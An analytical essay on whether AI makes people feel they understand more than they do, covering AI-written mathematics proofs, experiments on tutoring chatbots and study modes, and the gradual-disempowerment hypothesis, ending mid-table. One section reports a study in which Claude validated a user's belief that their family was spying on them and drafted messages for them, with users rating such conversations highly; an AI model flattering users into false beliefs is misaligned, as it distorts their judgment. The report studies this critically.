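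Other people may be less aware of what they don't understand. The mathematician Sang-il Oum told the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, that a growing number of people without mathematical training are writing papers in which an LLM finds a counterexample to some small problem. Some, he says, claim to have solved a problem without understanding the content. They may know that they don't understand the mathematics, but any who think that solving the problem proves they understand it would have an illusion of understanding, even if the solution is correct.

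A reader could also follow every line of an AI proof and feel they understand it without seeing why the method works. To check, they could try to explain the main idea, predict what would happen if they dropped one of the theorem's assumptions, or find an error deliberately added to another version of the proof. Nobody seems to have tested mathematicians this way on AI proofs.

The most likely illusion may be about what other people understand. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil describe an "illusion of explanatory completeness", in which people know that they don't understand something themselves but wrongly believe that the best experts do. When only people wrote proofs, readers could reasonably assume that the author of a new proof understood it. When an AI writes one, there may be nobody who understands it. A physicist who reads that AI has solved a famous problem might still assume that some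 mathematician can explain the solution, much as people in Sloman and Rabb's experiments may have borrowed their sense of understanding from scientists.

Researchers could test this by telling scientists outside mathematics that a theorem has been proved and asking how many people in the world could explain why it is true. Half would read that a mathematician wrote the proof, and half that an AI system wrote it and a computer checked it. If both groups gave similar answers for a proof that nobody had yet studied, that would be good evidence of an illusion.

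The gap between what scientists produce and what they understand can also grow without anyone losing understanding. Suppose AI systems produce 300 major proofs a year and mathematicians can work through 50 of them. Mathematicians would understand 50 more results each year, but the number they hadn't understood would grow by 250. They would be producing more and understanding a smaller share of it. They would understand less in total only if they lost skills or trained fewer successors.

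AI could leave scientists understanding less if it takes away the problems that students learn from. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, told 정 that LLMs are a strong temptation at the stage when students should be struggling with exercises. An LLM quickly gives them one answer, so they may miss the chance to look at a problem in several ways.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes what such a struggle taught him in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which in its simplest case says that no two positive whole cubes add up to another. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences. For the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, this gives:

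- 7, 19, 37, 61
- 12, 18, 24
- 6, 6

He noticed that the numbers in the second row rise by a constant amount. He then found that the same thing eventually happens with any power. For *n*th powers, repeated subtraction gives a row where every number is *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. He failed to prove the theorem but discovered a real pattern, which he would probably have missed if someone had handed him a proof.

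### The case for proofs that nobody understands yet

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, welcomes AI proofs. He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have always relied on results they haven't fully understood. They regularly use other people's theorems without studying the proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. AI proofs may also take many mathematicians to interpret, which Nguyen thinks could help the field decide what is worth understanding.

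The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Perhaps no single person understands the whole classification, but people wrote its parts and presumably understood what they wrote, so mathematicians could ask the author of a difficult step why it works. There may be no one to ask about a step in a new AI proof, although the AI system itself may be able to explain it.

Nguyen also compares hard problems to finding a ship's longitude, which once took great scientific effort and now takes a GPS receiver, and nobody misses the old methods. The comparison works well for people who only want to use a result. An engineer who needs to know that an algorithm will always finish on time can rely on a checked proof without reading it. But mathematicians often study a proof for methods they can use elsewhere, which a bare answer doesn't provide.

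How much this matters depends partly on whether people will still need those methods. If AI systems can also solve later problems, mathematicians will have less practical need for the ideas in any one proof. Their remaining reason to understand it would be that they value understanding for its own sake, as many do. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, even mathematicians who thought AI might surpass people at every mathematical task rejected the idea that this would leave mathematics "solved". Collas (2026) makes a similar point by quoting an older statement that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding".

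M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they criticize their own profession too little. In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, he points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish. He argues that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at it. Doğan wishes the medallists had used their influence to change what universities reward. For instance, a department could give as much credit for a clear explanation of an AI proof as for a new theorem.

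## Which ways of using AI produce real understanding?

People can gain real understanding from AI, and how they use it seems to matter more than whether they use it. The most promising designs leave part of the thinking to the user. For example, a chatbot might give a hint instead of an answer, or ask people to explain what they just read. These designs could raise understanding, lower false confidence, or do both, but few researchers have measured both outcomes. The one experiment that found signs of improvement in both had only about 21 people in each group.

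### One chatbot, several uses

Students can use the same chatbot to help them learn or to do their work for them. Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes compared the two uses in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students with access to AI scored higher on a test but did not rate their knowledge any higher. According to the chat logs, 61% of those who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both.

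Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in better essays than students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, that advantage was gone. Students who had used ChatGPT as a tutor, or in both ways, scored higher than students without AI on the tests in both sessions. But only about seven students had ChatGPT do all the work, and they chose to. Students who cared less about the topic may have delegated more, and they might have forgotten more anyway.

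Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other studies and found that AI raised learning by 0.19 standard deviations on average. Many of those studies tested systems built for teaching, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

Experiments that randomly assign people to different kinds of chatbot provide better evidence on design. Bastani and colleagues ran one in the Turkish high school, where a chatbot that gave hints protected students' learning but did not help them judge more accurately how much they had learned.

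### Four chatbots compared

Eleftheriou and colleagues built a system called Deep3 to test three alternatives to a standard chatbot. They randomly assigned 85 people, most of them university students, to one of four versions:

- **Standard:** The chatbot gave a full answer.
- **Explain back:** The chatbot explained something, asked users what they had understood, and corrected their mistakes. The researchers call this "future-self explanations".
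- **Contrast:** The chatbot added counterarguments or common misconceptions to its answer, with questions that users could choose to answer.
- **Guided hints:** The chatbot took users through a problem step by step and gave the solution only if they pressed a button for it.

Participants spent 6 to 8 minutes learning about an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes on a logic puzzle about coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher marked the answers.

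On the concept task, users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 and scored 1.90 out of 3. Those who explained the concept back rated theirs at 4.32 and scored 2.36. When both measures are converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the standard group's rating is 91 and its score is 63, while the explain-back group's rating is 83 and its score is 79. The gap between rating and score was therefore 28 points in the standard group and four in the explain-back group, mostly because the explain-back group scored higher, but also because it gave lower ratings. The conversion is rough, since someone who rates their understanding at 5 isn't necessarily predicting full marks.

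The researchers describe the explain-back group as underconfident. The numbers don't support this, because the group's ratings were still slightly higher than its scores.

The standard group averaged 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better the other groups did on each task.

| Compared with the standard chatbot | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Explain back | +0.74 (p = .073) | +0.70 (p = .097) |
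| Contrast | +0.32 (p = .970) | +0.74 (p = .080) |
| Guided hints | +0.56 (p = .254) | +1.14 (p = .002) |

All six differences favor the new designs, but only the effect of hints on the puzzle is statistically significant. The exact size of that effect is unclear because the paper describes it as a 45% improvement, or about 0.6 points, but also reports a full point for the contrast group, whose effect was smaller than that of hints. It is also unclear whether the explain-back group's lower self-rating was due to chance.

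The groups differed in other ways too. The standard chatbot gave long answers, while the new versions usually kept to one or two paragraphs. Only the new versions had buttons for summaries and quizzes. One user of the standard version complained of "too many details", so shorter answers might have helped even without hints or questions.

The groups may also have spent different amounts of time. According to the paper, people who explained the concept back finished that task faster, but its statistics seem to show that they took longer. If so, some of their advantage may have come from the extra time. To rule this out, researchers could give everyone short answers and the same amount of time, and change only whether the chatbot asks for an explanation.

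### Showing people how much help they take

In August 2026, Maier and colleagues kept full answers available but gave people feedback on how they used them. Their 704 British participants practiced ten fraction problems, such as (3/8 ÷ 5/8 + 1/3) × 5/9, and then solved six new ones without AI. The AI assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only to people who asked for it.

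After each practice problem, some participants saw a short note about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice on the next problem. A note might say that they had read the working instead of doing it themselves, but it never told them to ask for less help. Other participants earned fewer points for using more help. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had asked for no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

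| | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct on the unaided test | Actual minus predicted score (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | 0.93 |
| AI only | 18% | 62% | 0.53 |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% | 0.60 |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% | 0.68 |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% | 0.55 |

Maier and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If Jonas asks for the full answer on 20% of problems, his odds are 20/80, or 0.25. The odds ratio for feedback was 0.47, so feedback would lower his odds to about 0.12, and he would ask on roughly 10% of problems.

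The odds ratio for a correct answer on the unaided test was 1.51, so someone who would otherwise get 60% right would get about 69% right with feedback. That ratio describes the change for a given person. The average improvement across participants was smaller, about five percentage points, because many of them would have got nearly all the problems right, or nearly all wrong, with or without feedback.

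The effect on the test is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 2.33, so it just includes 1, which would mean no effect. The result counts as significant (p = .030) because the researchers had decided in advance to test only for an improvement.

Feedback seems to have worked by making people less likely to keep asking for full answers. People with and without it were about equally likely to ask for at least one. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback.

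The points did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve test performance. They made people less likely to use the assistant at all, so people may have missed useful guidance as well as answers. One participant asked for a push in the right direction "so i easily earn 5 points", so the scheme may also have shifted attention from the fractions to the score.

Participants who used AI with feedback did about as well on the test as those who practiced without AI. Participants who used AI alone did not do significantly worse than either group. Feedback therefore seems to help people who already use AI, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer AI with feedback to ordinary practice.

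### Where there was no false confidence to lower

All five groups underestimated their test scores, by between half a question and a whole one. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = .219). If AI generally inflated people's confidence in what they could do alone, the participants with AI should have overestimated their scores, or at least underestimated them by clearly less than the group without AI.

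Feedback did not change how accurately people predicted their scores or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so it may have raised their skill without improving their self-knowledge. Maier and colleagues designed the notes to help people monitor their own understanding, but people may simply have noticed that they weren't practicing.

Fraction problems may also be poorly suited to detecting an illusion of understanding. Participants saw the correct solution after every practice problem, so anyone who tried the problems could see how they were doing. They also knew that they would take the final test without AI. And solving a fraction problem means following a procedure, and Rozenblit and Keil found little or no illusion for procedures. Someone can learn to turn a fraction upside down and multiply without being able to explain why this works. The same people might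 overestimate their understanding after reading a chatbot's explanation of inflation.

### An AI tutor against a good class

The designs above beat a standard chatbot or matched practice without AI. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues found that one such design could also beat good teaching, at least for a single lesson. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes the experiment, which involved 194 students taking physics for the life sciences. In the first week, half learned a topic in class and half learned it at home with an AI tutor, and they swapped the following week.

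Students scored an average of 4.4 on a test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. They learned about twice as much from the AI, which implies an average starting score of about 2.8. The class was a demanding comparison because students there worked on problems in groups with feedback from an instructor.

According to The Hechinger Report, the tutor wrote only a few sentences at a time, revealed one step of a solution per message, and encouraged students to try a problem before seeing the answer. The researchers had given it the correct solutions and the feedback Kestin planned to give in class.

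The experiment shows that this tutor taught the material well, but not which feature made the difference. Students with the tutor could go at their own speed and get individual feedback, both of which are hard to provide in a class. A patient human tutor with the same notes might have done as well or better. The tests also came right after the lessons, so they don't show what students remembered a month later.

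Students felt more engaged and motivated with the AI tutor. The researchers also asked about enjoyment and "growth mindset", the belief that people can improve their abilities through effort. By Harvard's account, they did not ask students how much they felt they had learned. Without that rating, the experiment can't show whether students judged their extra learning accurately or overestimated it.

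Schools have also tested AI tutors under human supervision. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 British students aged 13 to 15 got help with mathematics from pre-written hints, a human tutor, or Google's AI tutor LearnLM. *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, reports that a human tutor approved or edited everything LearnLM wrote before students saw it, and that this kind of tutoring can improve results. The human tutor's review removed the AI's worst mistakes, a safeguard students would not have when using a chatbot at home.

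### Explaining in one's own words

Asking people to explain how something works is the oldest remedy for the illusion of explanatory depth. On its own, it makes people feel they understand the thing less well, but it doesn't teach them how it works.

Explaining can also help people learn if they have good material in front of them. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Michelene Chi and others, in which students who explained ideas to themselves while studying did better on tests. They also cite a 2013 experiment in which prompting students to explain mathematics problems improved their conceptual understanding more than extra practice did. A chatbot can combine the two uses of explaining by supplying the material, asking for an explanation and then pointing out the gaps.

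Suppose Maria asks a chatbot how a refrigerator cools. She closes the chat, writes her own explanation and gets stuck at the compressor. She then asks only about the compressor and tries again the next day. Her first attempt shows her what she doesn't know, which should lower any false confidence. The second gives her a chance to fill that gap. She could also predict what would happen if the refrigerant leaked out, then check her prediction.

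Maria's explanation can reveal what she failed to take in, but not what the chatbot got wrong or left out. If the chatbot told her that a refrigerator works by making cold air, she could repeat this fluently and become more confident in it. To catch such errors, she would need another source, or arguments for and against the answer like those Palod and colleagues tested.

Lowering felt understanding may not change what people do. In Elsayed and Verheyen's experiment, trying to explain ChatGPT didn't change students' willingness to submit its text as their own work. One reason may be that about 36% of the explanations described what ChatGPT is for, such as answering questions, rather than how it works. These students may not have noticed what they couldn't explain. Average willingness also started at only 2.90 on a 7-point scale, which left little room for it to fall.

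A third reason is that handing in a chatbot's essay is mainly a moral choice. Among the students who read the university's warning, those who came to see it as less acceptable also became less willing to do it. Changes in how well they felt they understood made no difference to their willingness. A teacher who wants students to check a chatbot's claims should therefore measure whether they do, rather than assume that humbler students will.

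### Study modes

AI companies now offer versions of their chatbots that try to teach. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes ChatGPT's study mode, which asks questions and gives hints before giving a full answer, and Gemini's Guided Learning, which explains a concept gradually and checks whether the user has followed. Claude's Learning Mode also asks follow-up questions and encourages reflection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*.

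OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports early results from a randomized trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. One group studied with ordinary online tools such as Google and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. The other two groups used slightly different versions of study mode. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the group without AI. In neuroscience, scores did not clearly differ.

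The comparison counts everyone who had access to study mode, including students who barely used it, so it may understate the benefit for those who used it more. Some students also had technical problems that left them less time for neuroscience. But OpenAI ran the trial on its own product and has not finished analyzing the data.

The trial also lacked a group using ordinary ChatGPT. Without one, it can't show whether the guidance helped or whether any good chatbot would have done as well. OpenAI doesn't report how much students thought they had learned either, so there is no evidence on whether study mode lowers false confidence. Researchers could easily fill both gaps by adding a group with ordinary ChatGPT and asking every student to predict their exam score.

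OpenAI is also testing ways to track learning over several months with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 in Estonia. The measures include how well students plan and monitor their studying, which a single exam can't capture.

Another option is to teach people how to use an ordinary chatbot. *Beyond Access* (2026) describes a summer statistics course in which students trained to ask for reasoning and hints did so more often. Students who worked this way showed promising results on a later quiz taken without help. But the study did not randomly assign students to the training, and the quiz comparison grouped them by how they had used the chatbot. Those who asked for reasoning and hints may have been more diligent students who would have done well under any method.

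### The price of effort

Designs that make people think usually take more effort to use. In the Deep3 experiment, people who used the contrast version reported the highest mental demand but also the least frustration. One reason for the low frustration may be that they could skip the chatbot's quizzes. It offered them about 2.5 per task, and they answered fewer than one. If the questions are optional, the people who most need them may never answer any, but requiring answers may drive people away.

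People may also like a tool less if it shows them what they don't know. Eleftheriou and colleagues worry that users who explain things back will feel less capable and stop using the tool, though their experiment was too short to test this. They expect that many students would keep using ChatGPT even if they liked Deep3, and suggest building similar features into the chatbots students already use.

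Withholding answers can cause other problems. Maier and colleagues cite research in which it discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system, and other research in which users got around the restrictions. In their own experiment, people who were less confident with fractions asked for full answers more often. With each extra point of confidence on a 5-point scale, the odds of asking fell to about a third. A chatbot that refuses to answer may therefore drive away the people it is meant to help.

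People may accept feedback more easily because they can still get the answer whenever they want it. Participants who received feedback also reported less mental effort than those whose points depended on how much help they used. But the feedback group had to confirm that they had read each feedback message before continuing. At home, many people would probably close these messages unread, as they do with other pop-ups.

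The extra effort is worthwhile only if people want to understand something. Someone who needs to halve a recipe can reasonably ask for the answer, and a lesson on fractions would be a nuisance. The harder case is a student who wants to learn but is tired and has an assignment due at midnight. A study mode that the student can switch off leaves the decision to them when the answer is most tempting.

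## Could AI explanations hide a wider loss of human comprehension?

AI explanations could hide a wider loss of comprehension, but nobody has shown that they do. The worry is that they might keep people feeling that they understand their laws, markets and public services while they understand them less and less, so that hardly anyone objects until the problem is difficult to fix. Experiments on individuals support some steps of this argument, but others are guesses about how whole societies behave over decades. The assumption that people rarely object when they feel they understand is too strong, because people have often fought changes that did not confuse them.

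### Gradual disempowerment and comprehension

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI takes over the work these depend on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that these systems serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace those people, governments and companies will have less reason to look after them, even if every AI system does what its operators ask.

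Loss of comprehension is a smaller part of their argument. They suggest that markets might become too fast and complex for people to make informed decisions or regulate them. People might come to know the world mainly through AI systems that select and interpret information for them. Politicians might ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens would then find government decisions harder to criticize, and any review of those decisions "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". In the most extreme version, AI systems write laws in a form that suits machines, and citizens live under rules they can't understand or navigate without AI help.

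These are possibilities, and Kulveit and colleagues have no measurements of how well people understand their laws now. They suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide. They also suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable enough that people can still navigate law, institutions and science on their own.

In their account, prosperity might hide the loss of influence, because people see little reason to complain when the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve. They don't claim that AI explanations would give people a false sense of understanding. That argument requires combining their hypothesis with the psychology of felt understanding.

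### The concealment argument

The combined argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The systems people depend on become harder to understand.
2. People learn about these systems mainly through AI.
3. AI explanations keep felt understanding high while actual understanding falls.
4. People demand simpler systems, training or independent checks mainly when they feel confused.
5. So the demand comes late, or never.

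A toy model can illustrate the delay, though its numbers are invented. Suppose both kinds of understanding run from 0 to 100, and people start to demand changes when their felt understanding falls below 60. Let *U* be actual understanding, *F* felt understanding, and *b* the amount that AI explanations add to the feeling alone:

*F* = *U* + *b*

If *b* is 0, people act once their actual understanding falls to 60. If *b* is 30, they don't act until it falls to 30. Suppose actual understanding starts at 70 and falls by two points a year. Without AI, people act after about five years. With AI, they act after about 20, when they understand half as much as they did after five. If actual understanding levels off at 35, people with AI never act.

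Setting *b* at 0 for a world without AI is unrealistic. Fernbach and colleagues showed in 2013 that people overrated their understanding of public policies, so the argument requires AI to add to an existing illusion. The model also treats a society as one person. A few thousand legislators, regulators and journalists may matter more than the average citizen, and they could keep their understanding while everyone else loses it, or the other way round.

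### Are institutions getting harder to understand?

Legal codes grew too long to read even without AI adding to them. San Francisco's municipal codes and resolutions run to nearly 16 million words, which would take more than four months to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, since nobody needs the whole code at once.

AI could make this worse, because it makes drafting easier and legislatures might pass longer laws. But it also makes old laws easier to prune. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* describes how the city and Stanford's RegLab used an AI tool to find every report that the code requires. The City Attorney's office then asked city departments which reports were obsolete or unnecessary, and proposed an ordinance to remove those requirements.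 According to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape*, the same lab has since searched 500 million words of state statutes, and New York's governor drew on the work for an executive order against outdated requirements.

A shorter code isn't always easier for outsiders to follow. Some of these reports may have been residents' only way to find out what a department was doing, and the departments that had to write them helped decide which were unnecessary.

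The case for a wider loss of human comprehension is stronger where institutions use AI to make decisions, because people then have to understand the AI as well as the rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the decisions of AI agents, systems that plan and act with some independence, as more complex and less understandable than those of conventional AI. Park (2026) writes in *Automation Without Understanding* that nobody yet has a systematic mathematical theory of how large neural networks form concepts. An official who approves an agent's decisions may know the relevant law and still be unable to explain why the agent refused one application and accepted another.

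### Learning about the state from a chatbot

People already ask chatbots about courts, taxes and state services. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in political conversations, people used AI much more for practical help than to express political views. Looking for information, writing and processing documents accounted for 89.5% of users' messages on political matters.

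These conversations show that some people use AI to deal with institutions, but not that it is the main way people do so. A study of chatbot conversations leaves out people who phone the tax office or ask a relative instead. Practical help may also have little effect on how much people think they understand. Someone who has a chatbot fill in a form probably knows that they couldn't explain the rules behind it. The illusion of understanding is more likely when people ask for an explanation, follow it easily and never have to use it.

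Governments also use automated tools to explain the law. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) introduce the term "simplexity" for when a government explains the law in clear and simple terms without pointing out its complexity or simplifying the law itself. They studied automated guidance across the US federal government from 2019 through 2023 (*Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*, 2025).

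Suppose Lena asks a tax agency's chatbot whether she can deduct the cost of her home office. It replies that she can if she uses the room only for work, but leaves out an exception that applies to her. The rule is wrong in her case, but it seems clear, so she doesn't call the agency for help. Confused callers give an agency a reason to ask for simpler law, which makes this the closest real practice to what the concealment argument describes. But printed leaflets left out exceptions long before chatbots did, and it is an open question whether automated guidance has reduced the pressure to simplify the law.

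### Would people still feel that they understood?

No laboratory study has tracked over several years how well people understand institutions, or how well they think they do. Short experiments on other subjects have had mixed results. Asking ChatGPT about objects such as zippers seemed to increase the illusion of understanding, but in the New Hampshire experiments ChatGPT users were less confident about explaining new topics. If AI also made people less confident about their understanding of institutions, they could feel confused sooner and so demand changes earlier.

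Two studies of politics come a little closer to answering this question. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that advises voters. Participants tended to say that they understood politics better afterwards, with a median answer of 5 on a 7-point scale. Compared with people who rarely or never used chatbots, daily users had 2.42 times the odds of reporting a larger gain. However, these ratings measure only how well people felt they understood. The frequent users may have learned more because they knew how to question a chatbot, or they may have trusted it more. People with a positive attitude to AI also reported larger gains.

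*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) looked at how people's political knowledge and confidence changed after they talked to an LLM. These changes depended more on how engaged people were and how capable they felt of dealing with politics than on the LLM's explanations. If that is right, there may be no single value of *b*, because the same explanation could add to one reader's knowledge but only raise another's confidence.

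Experience should also correct some false confidence. Someone who misunderstands their rights as a tenant for ten years will probably lose a deposit or an argument with a landlord. A constant bonus of 30 points is therefore hard to believe for rules that people use often. It is more plausible for subjects like electricity markets or bank regulation, which most people depend on but never have to explain or operate.

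### High ratings for troubling conversations

People may also fail to object because they like what an AI system tells them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave higher ratings to conversations that had the potential to disempower them. In this study, people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgments and actions don't reflect their own values. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

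The researchers sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude models classified each one by its potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. For all three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than rated interactions overall.

Many of these conversations concerned users' private lives. Claude might agree that a user's family was spying on them, or write messages for the user to send to a partner. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, only 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, though Anthropic points out that even a very low rate affects many people when so many use AI.

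The ratings are limited evidence. Each covered a whole conversation, so the user may have liked some other part of it. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

The study also didn't test users' understanding or ask whether they felt they understood. Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from the loss of skills. In their example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. By that standard, someone who can't explain tax law but files a correct return with AI help may have lost nothing important. The high ratings therefore show that user satisfaction is poor evidence that nothing is wrong, but they don't show that AI explanations hide a loss of comprehension.

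Conversations with signs that the user had already adopted a false belief still got better ratings than average. Those with signs that the user had acted against their own values on the AI's suggestion got much worse ratings. It seems that a false belief alone didn't bother people, but a bad result did. The contrast is partly due to the method, though, because the researchers counted expressions of regret as one of the signs that a user had acted against their values.

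Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training on people's preferences would make disempowering replies more common, as Nguyen's concern about clarity suggests it could. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out such replies, then picked among them with a preference model, a system that predicts which replies people would prefer. Picking higher-scoring replies made little difference to how many were disempowering. Training of this kind apparently neither caused nor corrected the problem on these prompts.

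### Alarms other than confusion

The fourth premise is the weakest. People often demand change because something has gone wrong, whether or not they understand why. A family that receives an impossible tax bill will complain. Opposition parties and rival companies look for failures because they gain from exposing them, and auditors look because it is their job. A court can make a government justify a decision after a single person sues, even if everyone else is content.

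Experts can raise an alarm before the public notices a problem. Park describes how a National Research Council committee warned in 1984 that US federal support for mathematics had quietly eroded while the country came to depend more on mathematics. Funding rose substantially over the next few years, but it never reached the committee's targets, and the commitment faded within a decade. Public confusion about mathematics probably had little to do with the rise in funding.

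Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly to gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they include only feedback that worsens the risks, and leave out conflict, political movements and other processes that could slow or reverse the trend. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

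Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ. This would make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely. It could also help people notice what they had lost, because they could compare their own country with one whose citizens still understood its laws.

The objection is strong for harms that people feel directly. Textile workers could see that the power loom threatened their living, and no explanation could have hidden that from them. The objection is weaker for a loss of comprehension, because people don't lose wages when they can no longer explain how their pension works. Jedlička also stresses that people respond to their interpretation of events rather than to the events themselves. If they get that interpretation from AI, it could stop a protest as easily as start one. He accepts that people could still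 lose control permanently and that some futures may end in disempowerment, but he claims that a smooth decline without major conflict is unlikely.

Explanations can reduce complaints even when they don't deceive anyone. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) cites research showing that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavorable ones, when authorities give understandable explanations that signal neutrality and respect. This is a benefit when the reasons are sound, but if they are only well written, someone may drop an appeal they would have won.

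On the other hand, confusion may never have led many people to demand simpler rules. In experiments on economic opinions by Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, people who failed to explain an issue moved closer to the economists' view. Confused citizens may likewise defer to officials, in which case an AI system that removes their confusion wouldn't prevent much protest.

The concealment argument therefore depends on whether the other warning signs still work. Suppose that in the toy model there is a 10% chance each year that some visible failure prompts reform, however well people feel they understand. The chance of going the extra 15 years without reform is then 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. If the yearly chance of reform is only 2%, the chance of going without it rises to about 74%. The lower yearly chance becomes more likely if auditors, journalists and judges all use the same AI system to understand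 the institutions they are supposed to check, because one mistake could then get past all of them.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives another reason why alarms might fail. Institutions tend to respond to visible crises and neglect slow, structural problems, and each crisis takes experts away from prevention. Sahoo estimates that human capacity to govern would decay past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some safeguards. The mechanism is plausible, but these figures come from a simulation and deserve little weight as forecasts. Still, a government busy with a crisis seems likely to put off dealing with a loss of comprehension.

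### Could people catch up later?

A late warning matters less if people can quickly relearn what they have lost. Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, reports that Sam Gilbert, a cognition researcher at University College London, doubts that AI will cause widespread deskilling. Gilbert recalls earlier fears that Google would make people stupid and television would shorten their attention spans, and thinks anyone making the argument again needs a good reason why this time is different. He also distinguishes the incentive to use an ability from the ability itself. For example, maps gave people less reason to memorize routes, but people can still memorize them.

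The concealment argument doesn't depend on AI damaging basic mental abilities. Gilbert's distinction is a good reason to doubt that it will, and Pillay notes that there are no long-term data to settle the matter. Even if people remain as capable as ever of learning how a pension system works, they still need years to do it and someone to learn it from.

A loss of comprehension is easier to see in a small profession than in the general public. Park argues that a country can't produce mathematicians on demand, because their training takes years and depends on people who are already trained. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told Pillay that society assumes experts will catch AI's mistakes while removing the effort through which people become experts. If the 500 specialists who understand a country's electricity market retire without successors, the public will still be able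 to learn what they knew, but not in time for the next blackout.

### The case for an AI interpreter

Most people have never understood the systems they depend on, and have relied on lawyers, accountants, union representatives, journalists and well-informed relatives to explain them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves compare the possible need for AI in parts of culture to the existing need for lawyers in the legal system. A client can get a fair contract without knowing contract law. Societies have long depended on such interpreters without losing control of their institutions, so dependence alone is not enough to cause that loss.

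AI gives this help to people who had no interpreter. Suppose Amina gets a letter that stops her housing benefit. A chatbot tells her that the office believes her income has risen and that she has 14 days to dispute this. She still knows little about housing law, but without the chatbot she might have ignored the letter and missed the deadline. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* connects conversations like this with research on administrative burden, the paperwork that public programs often impose on citizens.

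The voting-advice study suggests that such help can reach people who feel shut out of politics. Participants said the chatbot made politics more accessible because they needed less prior knowledge and didn't have to decipher complex terms. Compared with the most confident participants, those with fairly low confidence in their political abilities had 2.49 times the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge. These gains are self-reported, but the less confident participants had more room to improve than people who already followed politics closely.

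Unlike a leaflet or a news report, an AI interpreter can also detect what a reader hasn't grasped. It can prompt Amina to explain in her own words what she must prove, and point out that she has confused her income with her savings. Maier and colleagues showed that feedback on how people use AI can make them rely on it less. A public service could use similar methods to show people what they don't understand, so that they seek advice before they make a mistake.

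The toy model gives a very different result if AI raises actual understanding as well as the feeling of it. In each case below, people's understanding without AI starts at 70 and falls by two points a year.

| What AI adds | When people act | Actual understanding at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After about 5 years | 60 |
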